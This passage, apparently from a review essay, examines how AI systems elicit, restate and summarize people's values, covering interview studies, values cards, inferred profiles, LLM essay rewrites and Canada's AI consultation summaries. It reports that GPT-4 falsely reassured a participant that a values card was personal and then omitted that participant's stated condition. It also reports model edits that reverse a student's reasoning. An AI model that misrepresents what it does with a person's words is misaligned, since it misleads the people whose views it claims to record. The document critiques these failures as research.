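They weren't rushing. On the disputed pairs, people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average against 9.1, for one pair). What did go with wavering was a close call. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weight each person gave to each fact about a patient, such as years on the waiting list, and calculated how far apart the two patients were by that person's own lights:

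$$\text{gap}=\Bigl|\sum_j \beta_j\,(p_j^A-p_j^B)\Bigr|$$

Here $p_j^A$ and $p_j^B$ are the two patients' values for fact *j*, and $\beta_j$ is the person's weight for it. On the disputed pairs, people with a larger gap gave more stable answers (a rank correlation of 0.54). Answers on close calls are therefore less reliable, but they are also the most informative for learning the weights, because they show where a person's judgment switches from one patient to the other.

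The researchers themselves raise a less worrying interpretation, that some people were indifferent. A person who thinks two patients have an equal claim can pick A on Monday and B on Tuesday without changing their mind. A forced choice can't distinguish this from real wavering. Either way, a system that records "prefers A" records a firmer preference than the person has.

The same project trained a separate model on each session's answers. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, and models of two different people agreed on about 73%. This small gap is not a fair measure of how much more people resemble themselves than strangers, because the models of the same person learned from one session each, while the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions. Even for a simulated participant who followed fixed rules, models from different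 sessions agreed only 89% of the time, so a good part of people's apparent inconsistency comes from the limited data in each session.

Repeated choices show that people waver, but not what they are thinking. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about three pairs of patients, including two pairs from the earlier research. In one pair, patient A has a dependent, has waited longer and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B has no dependents and would gain 20 years. One participant chose A because 10 years could let a parent see a child into adulthood. Another thought the pros and cons canceled out and chose A because A had waited longer.

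A survey would record the same answer for both participants, but if B had waited longer instead, the second would presumably have switched and the first would not. This is the loss of reasons from the classification above, but it happens before any AI is involved, because the form has no box for reasons.

In the interviews, participants also described rules that a weighted sum can't express. Half used thresholds or similar devices. Some considered whether a person had dependents, but not how many. Others counted waiting time only once it reached five years, the point at which they had heard that life expectancy on dialysis becomes a concern. Some used a fact only to break ties. Most liked the idea of weighting the facts but could say only which weights were bigger, not what the numbers were.

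Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their minds about what was relevant while explaining their views. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. With only 20 people, these counts are weak evidence of how common such responses are, and people's explanations may not match how they decided. Still, the interviews show that a clean set of pairwise choices can hide quite different views, some half-formed.

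### What an interview can add

The obvious way to learn what people leave out is to ask them. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of this approach, called generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes about which articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Depending on the version, it invented cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. It then predicted their judgments of new cases. For comparison, other people wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead.

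In an experiment with 388 participants, the interviews did better than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three topics, though the difference on the moral topic could have been due to chance. People found answering questions no harder than writing, and often easier.

Unlike choices or ratings, an interview lets people give their reasons, and the interviewer can raise cases they hadn't thought of. One participant objected to taking bread from a closed shop because of the damage to the store. Someone else wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu, which his written rule would have rejected.

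Conversation doesn't replace a questionnaire, however. *AI and My Values* (2026) compared two charts of each participant's values, one that a model inferred from their chats and one from a standard survey. Shown the two without labels, 75% of participants thought the survey's chart represented them better. The model did well on some items that the survey handled poorly, but it had little evidence about values that never came up in the chats.

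More recent tests measure whether models ask the right questions without help, and the results are mostly poor. In *PrefDisco* (2025), models could take five turns to discover a user's preferences but asked only 1.48 questions on average. In 29% of the combinations of model and task, the model's attempt at a personalized answer fit the user worse than a generic one. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) still describes models as answering by default and silently filling in whatever the user left out.

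Asking more questions won't help if the person can't answer them. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. All 25 needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. When people had been unsure about a feature, they stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The researchers then built simulated shoppers who learn what they want in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full list of preferences. When it had five turns of conversation to learn them, the shopper and model together found the right item 27.6% of the time.

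Each simulated shopper has a target item from the start and "forms" a preference by discovering what the target is like. The simulation therefore tests whether a model can help people find an answer that already exists. The 25 real people had no target, and nobody checked whether they would state the same preferences a week later.

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a DeepSeek model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten questions on fixed psychological themes and a few follow-ups tailored to their answers. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers.

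| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| Other participants' most common answer | 40.7% |

An hour of conversation did essentially nothing to improve predictions of people's choices. An auditing model, Claude Opus 5.5, found that in 85% of the errors it examined, the transcript held no evidence that separated the person's choice from the alternatives, so the predictor mostly hadn't overlooked the answer. The transcripts did help GPT-5 guess personality types, raising its success rate from 33% to 54%.

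GATE probably did better because GPT-4 asked about the topic it would have to predict. Ten questions about the father's character might show that he is cautious and close to his daughter, yet leave the second AI reader as open to the proposal as before. A single question about the proposal would do more, but someone would have to anticipate it. There may also be a limit to what any interview can achieve. Su, Liu and Hu compared the predictions with one set of answers per person, and if people's answers to dilemmas vary as their answers about kidneys do, even a perfect account of someone would fail to predict some of them.

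### Losing a meaning or fixing an open one

The man who accepted the .edu address fits either explanation of what goes wrong. Perhaps he had always been happy with .edu addresses and forgot to mention them, so his rule left out part of his view. Or he may have had no view until he saw the address. We can't tell which from the transcript.

Asking again on another day and in another form can help show whether a person has a settled view. If the father ranks the plans, prices them and discusses them, and the same one always comes last, then he has a settled view and a profile that contradicts it is wrong. The kidney research suggests that settled views will be common, since people hardly ever changed their answers on easy cases. A developer whose system drops the words "only if a teacher reads" therefore can't defend the omission by saying that people construct their preferences when asked.

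The argument is much stronger for numbers. A reward function needs an exact weight for learning relative to supervision, and the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed could not supply exact weights even for choices they had just explained. The father's comment doesn't settle whether the weight should be 0.2 or 0.3, so whoever writes the number is deciding something he left open. The same is true of ranking plans he finds about equally good.

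It isn't necessarily wrong for an assistant to decide something a person has left open. Slovic quotes advice he wrote with Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein that people who survey the public about the environment should work as architects who build a defensible expression of value, not as archaeologists who uncover one. But in that work, the person being surveyed helps build it. An assistant that decides without telling the person leaves them out, and they may never learn there was a choice to make.

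Discussing a dilemma with a language model risks changing the priorities people report. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a preregistered experiment, 200 adults either discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini or only read a fixed AI answer to it. The conversations temporarily shifted people's reported priorities toward more personal values. Li and colleagues found no shift in 2023, but they compared the overall share of "yes" answers between groups, which would miss individual changes that cancel out.

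Such shifts may not last. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that changes in people's preferences while they made a decision had faded a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Someone who approves an AI's account of their values at the end of a chat may be approving a view that the chat produced and that will soon fade. The district could record the father as undecided about the second AI reader, explain to him how it would work, and ask him what he thinks then and again a week later. If his two answers differ, "undecided" is still the accurate entry.

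## What changes when an AI restates one person's views?

Suppose the father does have a settled view, and his comment contains all of it. The smallest change an AI can make to the comment is to tidy its wording. People often ask for this, and most of them probably assume it leaves their meaning unchanged.

### Rewording

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) begins with a trial in which 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote alone. The other 55 could use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, however they liked, and 27 of them let it write roughly 40% or more of the text. A language model then classified the essays as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these 27 heavy users than among the people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided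 essays were neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would be.

The trial can't really show that the chatbot watered down people's opinions. It randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how heavily to use it, and someone with no strong view about money is probably happier to let a machine write the essay. The questionnaire beforehand covered AI and writing habits but not money, so the essays can't be compared with participants' earlier opinions. Heavy users reported that their essays were less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone. People who used the chatbot only for information or advice wrote essays much like the unaided ones.

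A second experiment suits the question better because it began with human text. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised a first draft after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. On a map of the embeddings, the students' changes were small and went in many directions. The models' changes were mostly larger and all went in much the same direction, into an area that contained no student essays.

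One student concluded that America was "perhaps" not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to revise for grammar, changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It replaced both nouns with more formal ones but reversed their order, so the reason now contradicts the conclusion, which Haiku kept. The edit also dropped the "perhaps" and added that America will not be ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

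GPT-5 mini made a less obvious change to another essay. The student had listed four objections before supporting the cars: they don't eliminate accidents, people need time to learn the technology, other industries would lose money, and the car sometimes isn't equipped to make a decision. The model kept the student's conclusion but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. The student might well approve of this version because the conclusion is still theirs, but a reader can no longer see which objections the student had weighed.

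Abdulhai and colleagues say that conclusions often change, but they support this with examples, and most of their numbers don't measure changes in conclusions. Their main measure is how far an essay's embedding moves. Frias and others found that embeddings can barely change when meaning is reversed, so the swap of benefits and drawbacks might hardly affect this measure. The measure also responds to changes that have little to do with meaning. In their general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used far more adjectives, which makes an essay sound less like its author even if every claim stays the same.

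Their finding that even grammar edits change the meaning needs similar caution. Without the expert's comments, grammar edits moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding map. With the comments, they moved them by 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. But the experts had commented on claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model given those comments and told to fix the grammar had conflicting instructions. The "minimal" edits moved the essays several times as far as the grammar edits did, but the prompt didn't ask for minimal edits. It told the model to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count".

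Asking an AI only to fix grammar seems to change little on average, but it occasionally changes what matters most. The models tested were also their developers' small, cheap ones, and the strongest models of late 2026 may make such changes less often.

To see whether people take more care when their reputation is at stake, Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews from a 2026 AI conference that forbade AI-written reviews and showed reviewers' names to senior colleagues. They picked about 9,000 papers that each had one human review and one that detection software classed as AI-written. The AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility, while the human reviews were 32% more likely to name clarity as a strength. The AI-written reviews also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. This is decent evidence that the criteria shift when a model writes the review.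 It doesn't show that the model distorted a reviewer's opinion, because nobody knows what those reviewers thought of the papers or whether they had read them.

### Values cards

Other systems try to describe the person rather than polish their text. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans and write a "values card" for each. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion people use to make choices and care about for more than practical reasons. If someone is picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, whether it is intimate enough for a real conversation would count as a value, but whether it is open would not, because that matters only for practical reasons.

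The interview goes like this:

1. The participant picks one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. A Christian girl is considering an abortion, a parent has a son who won't do his homework, or someone wants to know what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The participant writes what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.
2. GPT-4 asks what the participant pays attention to when making similar choices. If the reply is a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is there to protect. If the participant gets stuck, it can ask for a story from their own life, or about somebody they admire.
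3. GPT-4 checks which of these criteria matter in themselves and leaves out the merely practical ones.
4. Another prompt turns what remains into a card with a title, a one-sentence instruction, and a short list of things to look for.
5. Before showing the card to the participant, the software compares it with earlier participants' cards. If it finds a match, the participant sees the earlier card instead and says how well it fits. Otherwise the participant can ask for changes to the new card.

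Ninety-seven percent of participants completed a card, including people who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". In a survey afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented. The matching step left 85 different cards, so each stands for about six people on average. This is merging, in the sense used above, but 95% of the people affected felt that the shared card represented them well.

The cards then go into a *moral graph*, a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a given situation. GPT-4 writes short stories about someone who moves from one card's value to another's, for example from instilling discipline in a child to sparking the child's curiosity. If most participants say the person in the story became wiser, the graph gets an arrow between the two cards. Klingefjord and colleagues picked the winning cards with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages,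 which gives a card more credit for beating cards that have beaten others.

After seeing where their own card had ended up, 89% of participants thought its position was fair. Two separate groups of 300 Americans tried a simpler process of writing comments and voting on them, and gave it lower ratings. But GPT-4 wrote each story to make the move look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people.

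These ratings are high, but they come from a general question about whether the values people submitted and voted for expressed what they care about. A person can truthfully say yes even when something important is missing. One interview that Klingefjord and colleagues publish in full shows how this could happen.

The participant, a Christian, first wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not have the abortion. After several questions, GPT-4 offered a card called "Religious Adherence", which instructed ChatGPT to help the user adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant agreed, "As long as the person is a Christian", and explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. GPT-4 replied that the card was personal and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, but the participant still refused. GPT-4 then asked whether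 the card was right for the participant's own conversations with ChatGPT. The participant answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 thanked them for submitting the value, though the card did not include that condition.

GPT-4's reassurance was also misleading. The researchers were collecting values for a model that many people would use, and they count it as a strength that a card applies beyond the question that produced it. A system that followed this card would help a Muslim adhere to Islam, which the participant had objected to three times.

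The participant's view that the girl should not have an abortion had disappeared even earlier. Klingefjord and colleagues intend this, because they regard such views as ideology and want to find the personal value behind them. That may make agreement between people easier, but the participant had come to say what ChatGPT should tell the girl, and the card no longer specifies that. This is only one transcript, and an unusual one, since the researchers' software rated its opening message the most ideological of all answers to the abortion question.

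Still, the card format makes it easy to lose a condition. A card lists things to look for, so the father's "only if a teacher reads what they tell her" might become "OPPORTUNITIES for a teacher to stay involved". A model with that card would look for such opportunities but could carry on if it found none.

### Profiles that a model infers from ratings

A system can also describe people who have never stated their values at all, by working backwards from their judgments. This is how the value profiles of Sorensen and colleagues come about. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, reads some of a person's past ratings, such as how toxic they found certain texts, and writes a short description with entries like "High tolerance for offensive language". A smaller model then predicts the person's other ratings from this description. The figure mentioned earlier, that the profiles keep 70% or more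 of the usable information in the ratings, holds for each of four large datasets. (In one of the four, each "rater" is a single value, right or duty and not a person, so there is much less to sum up.)

The obvious question is what the other 30% or so consists of. Sorensen and colleagues don't break it down, but there are several candidates:

- Details about particular cases. If a new question closely resembles one that the person has already answered, the old answer is a better guide than any general description.
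- Habits that are awkward to put into words, such as always avoiding the ends of a scale.
- Mistakes by the predictor, which may fail to use something that the profile does contain.
- Wrong guesses about the reason for a rating. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several different values can fit the same ratings, and that the model may pick one arbitrarily.

The wrong guesses are the most worrying because they attribute to people values they don't hold. Say the father approves a plan in which a teacher reads the chats and rejects one in which a contractor audits the tutors. Both "trusts teachers" and "distrusts private companies" fit these ratings, but the two profiles would predict different answers if the district offered to have its own inspectors read the chats. A third rating might show which profile is right, but nothing in the first two indicates that a third is needed.

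A profile that keeps 70% of the information may still capture little about the individual. Sorensen and colleagues replaced everyone's personal profile with one of eight shared profiles, whichever fitted best. For political opinions and judgments of toxicity, the predictions were about as good as before. Just two shared profiles kept 51% of the usable information about political opinions and 60% of it about toxicity. On questions like these, it seems a profile can do well mainly by placing people in the right broad group. If parents' ratings of AI plans work the same way, "wary of AI in schools" could be a good profile of the father by this measure, even though it doesn't mention the teacher. Shared profiles lost much more information on the hate speech and moral judgment datasets, so individual profiles mattered more there.

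### Values from casual conversation

Everyday conversation gives a model far more material than ratings do, though most of it isn't about values. For *AI and My Values*, 20 people in their twenties chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions told it to behave like a good friend and did not mention values. A model then used each person's chats to fill in a standard 57-question questionnaire on their behalf. The questionnaire measures 19 values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as achievement, tradition and caring for nature.

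The model's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with people's own scores, so the model got the rough order of their values right more often than not. On single questions, it gave the same answer as the person 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Coming within one point is fairly easy on a six-point scale. If people used all six answers equally often, a system that always answered 4 would do it half the time.

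In the blind comparison, 15 of 20 people (75%) preferred the survey's chart. If they had chosen at random, 15 or more would have picked it about 2% of the time. The preference is probably real, but the percentage is only a rough estimate because the sample was so small.

The disagreements are more informative than the averages. Here are five from the interviews, each about a different participant. A rating of 1 means "not like me at all" and a 6 means "very much like me".

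| What the question asks about | Model | Person | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living in a secure and stable country | 2 | 5 | The subject never came up, and the model took silence for indifference |
| Caring for nature | 2 | 6 | He had talked about meditation, which he connects with nature and the model did not |
| Being wealthy | 2 | 5 | The model's evidence included a cheap kebab he had for lunch |
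| Having power over what people do | 5 | 2 | The model turned playful questions to the chatbot into a taste for control |
| Never being shamed | 6 | 3 | She is shy, and the model took this for worry about what others think |

Most of these are additions, in which the model attributes to someone an attitude they don't recognize. Even though national security never came up, the model claimed that the man didn't care about it. Leaving the subject out would have been more faithful, but a questionnaire has no box for "we never talked about it", so the model had to guess.

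But the person's own answer isn't always better. One woman gave nature a 5, then decided the model's 2 was fair because she does little to protect it. Another realized that she had misread some of the survey questions and that the model had interpreted them correctly.

The participants also rated answers that a model wrote on their behalf to questions about wealth, community and topics they chose. They didn't know how the model had produced each answer. On a scale from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"), answers based on the chats averaged 77% and answers based on the survey scores averaged 73%. With only 20 participants, a gap that small is weak evidence that the chats worked better. Answers based on randomly chosen values scored 51%, presumably because a friendly, general answer sounds a bit like anyone, so the baseline for comparison is about 51% rather than 0%.

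The ratings mix what an answer claims with how it sounds. Participants sometimes said they agreed with an answer but would never have put it that way. The reverse can also happen, so an agent that writes opinions for an absent user could sound convincingly like them while taking a position they reject.

### Giving a model someone's values to work with

Even an accurate profile of a person's values has no effect until a system uses it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used people's own answers to the same 57-question survey, so no model had to guess their values. The researchers picked 152 varied profiles from a sample of 959 Americans and tested whether a model's advice would reflect each one. Most of the tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. A language model wrote 1,501 dilemmas for the project, and the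 researchers tested the methods on a portion held back from training.

Their method chooses which values to bring up in each answer. For every value *v*, it multiplies two numbers:

$$s_v = u_v \cdot r_v$$

Here $u_v$ is how much the person cares about the value compared with their own average, and $r_v$ is a language model's rating of the value's relevance to the question (0, 0.5 or 1). The prompt includes the two highest-scoring values, along with up to two relevant values that the person cares about less than average, which the model should play down.

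Suppose the father asks whether his daughter should use an AI tutor, and his survey answers give these invented scores:

| Value | $u_v$ | $r_v$ | $s_v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Freedom of thought | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Tradition | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |

The model would then write advice that favors security and freedom of thought and plays down achievement. To test this, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had GPT-4o-mini rate how strongly each piece of advice expressed the relevant values, then compared the resulting ranking with the one in the person's profile.

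| What the model received | Rank correlation with the profile |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| The full profile of 19 values | 0.29 |
| Only the values that matter for the question | 0.37 |
| The same, plus a nudge to the model's internal activity | 0.48 |
| The same, plus extra training for each value | 0.52 |

The model did worse with the full profile than with a small part of it. Leaving out most of what is known about a person can therefore make the result more faithful, if the system keeps the right part. But some of the improvement is built into the test, because the prompt names the person's top values for the question and the test then checks whether those values rank highest.

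Human readers saw a much smaller effect. When 51 people rated the advice, the two chosen values scored 4.62 out of 6 with the short prompt and 4.44 without any personalization, a difference of 0.19 before rounding. The readers did not rate the two methods at the bottom of the table, which might have had a larger effect. They also rated only which values the advice expressed, so we can't tell from these results whether the people with those profiles would have found it true to them.

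The method was also least effective for people whose top values were power, status, achievement or wealth. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that training has made the model cautious and considerate by default, which makes it better at expressing care for others than at expressing ambition. An ambitious person might get advice that plays down what they care about most, even when the prompt lists their priorities correctly.

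The father's condition, "a teacher reads what they tell her," is not one of the survey's 19 values, so no score on this test would preserve it. Two parents with identical profiles could disagree about whether a teacher should read the chats at all, and the system couldn't tell them apart.

### Does interviewing help?

The headline figures can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things, and none measures how much of a person's meaning the restatement preserved. The 89.1% for values cards is a share of people who felt represented, the 70% for value profiles is a share of predictive information, and the 0.58 and 0.52 are correlations with a survey.

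The changes differed roughly by task. When the model had the person's own words, as with the essays and the interview about abortion, it lost or altered conditions, hedges and reasons. When it had to infer values from ratings or small talk, the main risk was that it would add something. Loss of priority is clearest in the advice, where the model often failed to put a person's top priority first even though it had that information.

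There are also signs that AI revision pulls a text toward what the model would have written anyway. The revised essays moved in the same direction whichever model revised them, and Abdulhai and colleagues describe that direction as more favorable to self-driving cars. The heavy users' essays about money were more often neutral, so the pull can also be toward the middle. The trouble with expressing ambition fits the same pattern. This is a guess based on quite different experiments, but if it is right, people with unusual views stand to lose more when an AI restates them.

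Interviewing should help most by filling gaps in the material. With a single question, the chatbot would have learned that its user cared about national security. A questionnaire did so well against a month of conversation for the same reason, because it covers everything. But the earlier experiments with interviews suggest that questions add almost nothing unless they cover the choices at issue.

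An interview can't protect an answer from changes made when it is turned into a card. The Christian participant stated the crucial condition without being asked and repeated it when GPT-4 pushed back. The condition is in the transcript but missing from the card. Asking more questions would have lengthened the transcript without changing the card.

A researcher could fairly easily measure how much is lost at this step. They could ask a model to predict participants' answers to new questions, once from the transcript and once from the card, and compare both predictions with the participants' actual answers. For this participant, one of the questions should be whether ChatGPT ought to help a Muslim user adhere to Islam, since the answer is plainly no based on the transcript but yes based on the card.

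## Whose views disappear when an AI summarizes many people's comments?

The participant with the values card could look at it and object. People who answer a public consultation rarely get that chance, and a summary has to leave out most of what they wrote. A school district that turns 3,000 comments into six sentences can't keep the father's condition, "only if a teacher reads what they tell her", so an omission doesn't show that the summary is bad. It matters more whether the summary leaves out some kinds of people's views more than others, and whether a reader can still tell that those people exist.

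At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyze public comments on proposed rules, according to Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) in *DOCKET*. These comments can influence the final rule. When agencies added a provision to a final rule, they adopted the wording of 26% of the comments that Spangher and colleagues had matched to it. An official can't adopt the wording of a comment that an AI summary omits. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), who want AI to support large-scale democratic deliberation, concede in *Position* that model-written summaries often underrepresent minority views.

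### Outnumbered people and unusual opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* uses DeliberationBank, the dataset of opinions and ratings described earlier, to compare 18 language models, ranging from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to a tiny version of Qwen3. To study minorities, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good or bad for the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. The models summarized the opinions, and DeliberationJudge, the small model trained on human ratings, predicted how well each summary represented each person.

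The researchers defined a minority in two ways. First, they asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted everyone who said yes. Second, they used embeddings to find opinions with unusual content. For the tariff question, software divided people into supporters, opponents and neutrals, then picked out the 10% in each camp whose texts lay furthest from their neighbors. For the AI question, which has no sides, it did the same within eight groups of similar opinions.

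By either definition, minorities got lower scores than everyone else:

| Group | Question | Gap on the 0-to-1 scale | Gap in rating points (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt outnumbered | Tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.64 |
| Felt outnumbered | AI in their lives | about 0.02 | about 0.16 |
| Unusual content | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Unusual content | AI in their lives | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Chosen at random | Both | 0.001 to 0.002 | about 0.01 |

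The last column is a conversion in which one rating point equals 0.125 on the judge's scale. The researchers also trained the judge on comparisons between summaries, which they scored from −1 to 7, so ordinary ratings from 1 to 5 take up only the middle half of its scale. The largest gap is therefore equivalent to about two in three members of the minority rating the summary one point lower. That is a modest loss per person, but about as large as the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models (0.07).

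A better model might not help much. Across all ten of the study's questions, the average gap under the content-based definition was 0.036, and every model's gap was between 0.031 and 0.040. The order in which the models read the opinions made no clear difference.

The two definitions identify mostly different people. Fewer than 10% of the people in at least one group were in both. On the tariff question, the published figures imply that the groups shared about 18 members, compared with about 12 expected by chance for two unrelated groups of the same sizes. One person who felt outnumbered had written that they weren't sure about the tariffs and wanted more data, which is not a rare opinion. Another person, whose content was unusual but who didn't feel outnumbered, used AI to help ferment kombucha.

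A summary of 1,000 opinions should probably leave out the comment about kombucha, so some of the gap isn't a fault. Neither definition is designed to find the group a school board would most need to hear about. If 100 of 1,000 parents oppose AI tutors for the same reason, their comments resemble each other, so the software won't flag them as unusual. Those parents also won't report being a minority if they assume that most parents agree with them.

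The random groups show that group size doesn't cause the gap, but the judge may still give lower scores to hesitant or odd texts, whatever the summary contains. The existing human ratings could be used to check this. If the raters with unusual opinions also gave lower ratings, the finding would no longer depend on the judge.

### Canada's AI consultation

In October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a government ministry, asked the public 26 questions about the country's AI strategy. It received over 64,600 answers from more than 11,300 people. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped find themes in the answers, and human reviewers validated and refined the results.

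Mahajan audited the six-sentence summaries of two topics, education and trust, against 5,253 responses from about 2,860 people, most of whom answered on both topics. The education summary covered the public 9.1% worse than six randomly chosen responses would have, and the trust summary 8.0% worse. The summaries effectively excluded 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust. In the critical groups that Mahajan highlights, they excluded between 33% and 88% of people.

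The overall exclusion rates can be set aside because Mahajan's cutoff of one standard deviation below the average would exclude about 16% of people under almost any summary. The rates at other cutoffs also look close to those of a bell curve. On education, 31.8% of people fall more than half a standard deviation below the average, compared with 30.9% in a bell curve, and 1.6% fall more than two below, compared with 2.3%. If ISED had improved the summary so that everybody's score rose equally, the cutoff would have risen too, and the same people would still count as excluded.

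The comparison with random responses is more informative because it shows whether the summary did better than a simple baseline. Mahajan drew six participants at random, treated their texts as the summary, calculated everyone's coverage, and repeated this 2,000 times.

| Topic | Average coverage, official summary | Average coverage, random responses | Standard deviation of the random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
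| Education | 0.514 | 0.565 | 0.024 |
| Trust | 0.533 | 0.579 | 0.022 |

Each official summary is about two standard deviations below the random average. If the draws follow a bell curve, roughly one in 60 would do worse. (Mahajan reports a probability below one in 1,000, which is hard to square with these figures unless the draws are far from bell-shaped.)

But participants' texts have an advantage in this comparison that is unrelated to whose views they contain. They are often personal and conversational, like the texts they are meant to represent, while the ministry wrote formal policy prose. Mahajan also joined each person's answers to as many as three sub-questions into one text, so the random "summaries" consist of six whole responses, while the official ones consist of six single sentences. Because wording affects embeddings, a response may be closer to another response than to an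 official sentence that expresses the same view better. Mahajan's methods include an appropriate check, a version of the official summary rewritten to remove differences of style, but the results don't include a figure for it.

The result is also weaker on the Wasserstein distance, the measure that accounts for proportions. Lower is better, and the official summaries scored 0.706 for education and 0.684 for trust, against random averages of 0.671 and 0.665. The differences are about 1.6 and 0.8 standard deviations, so the official summary on trust did about as well as an ordinary random draw.

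### Which Canadians had low scores?

The pattern across groups is the most interesting part of the audit, and it doesn't depend on the exact cutoff. Software sorted the responses on each topic into clusters of similar texts, and GPT-4o-mini named each cluster after reading the ten responses nearest its center. These are some of the clusters:

| Topic | Name of cluster | Responses | Share below the cutoff |
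|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
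| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Scepticism towards AI's trustworthiness | 415 | 2.4% at most |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

The link between criticism and exclusion, which Mahajan calls unambiguous, is less clear in the table. On both topics, a large skeptical cluster has almost nobody below the cutoff. (The 2.4% is calculated from Mahajan's totals for the topic, which leave at most ten excluded people for that cluster.) And half of the people who wanted transparency and regulation fall below the cutoff, although ISED's trust summary begins with transparency and accountability and goes on to certification, audits and penalties. Their low scores therefore can't be the result of ISED ignoring their subject.

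That cluster's name may be wrong, since it rests on ten of the 251 responses. Length may also matter. On both topics, the shortest fifth of responses scored almost 0.04 lower than comparable longer ones, about a third of a standard deviation. People below the cutoff on one topic had 6.65 times the odds of being below it on the other. Mahajan takes this as a sign that AI summaries may miss some citizens' views because of how they write. It could equally mean that the coverage score works badly for their style of writing.

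Another possible explanation is that coverage partly measures whether people accepted the question. ISED asked how Canada should build AI skills. A skeptic who wrote about what AI does to schoolchildren would be close to a summary about schools because they were still discussing education, unlike someone who opposed AI altogether. This is a guess, but it fits the contrast between the two education clusters at 0.7% and 40.3%. If it is right, the views that disappear are those of people who reject the premise of a consultation, which would be a serious loss even if milder criticism survives.

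ISED's education summary begins by stating that respondents "had a clear view" that Canada needs both broad digital literacy and advanced AI expertise. Yet about 35% of the education responses are in the three clusters whose names suggest criticism or opposition. Those respondents may not all disagree with ISED's sentence, but "a clear view" seems a poor description of what the public wrote. The summary does list concerns about lost jobs, environmental harm and dependence on AI, but presents them as "reinforcing the need for human-centred education". A parent who raised these concerns as reasons to keep AI out of schools would find them used to support a different conclusion.

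The trust summary is better in this respect. It includes the sentence "Many expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI", followed by demands for strict regulation. In a separate section on overall considerations, ISED also reported that people were divided between optimism and skepticism. Mahajan compared each set of responses only with the six sentences on its own topic, so the audit does not count that section.

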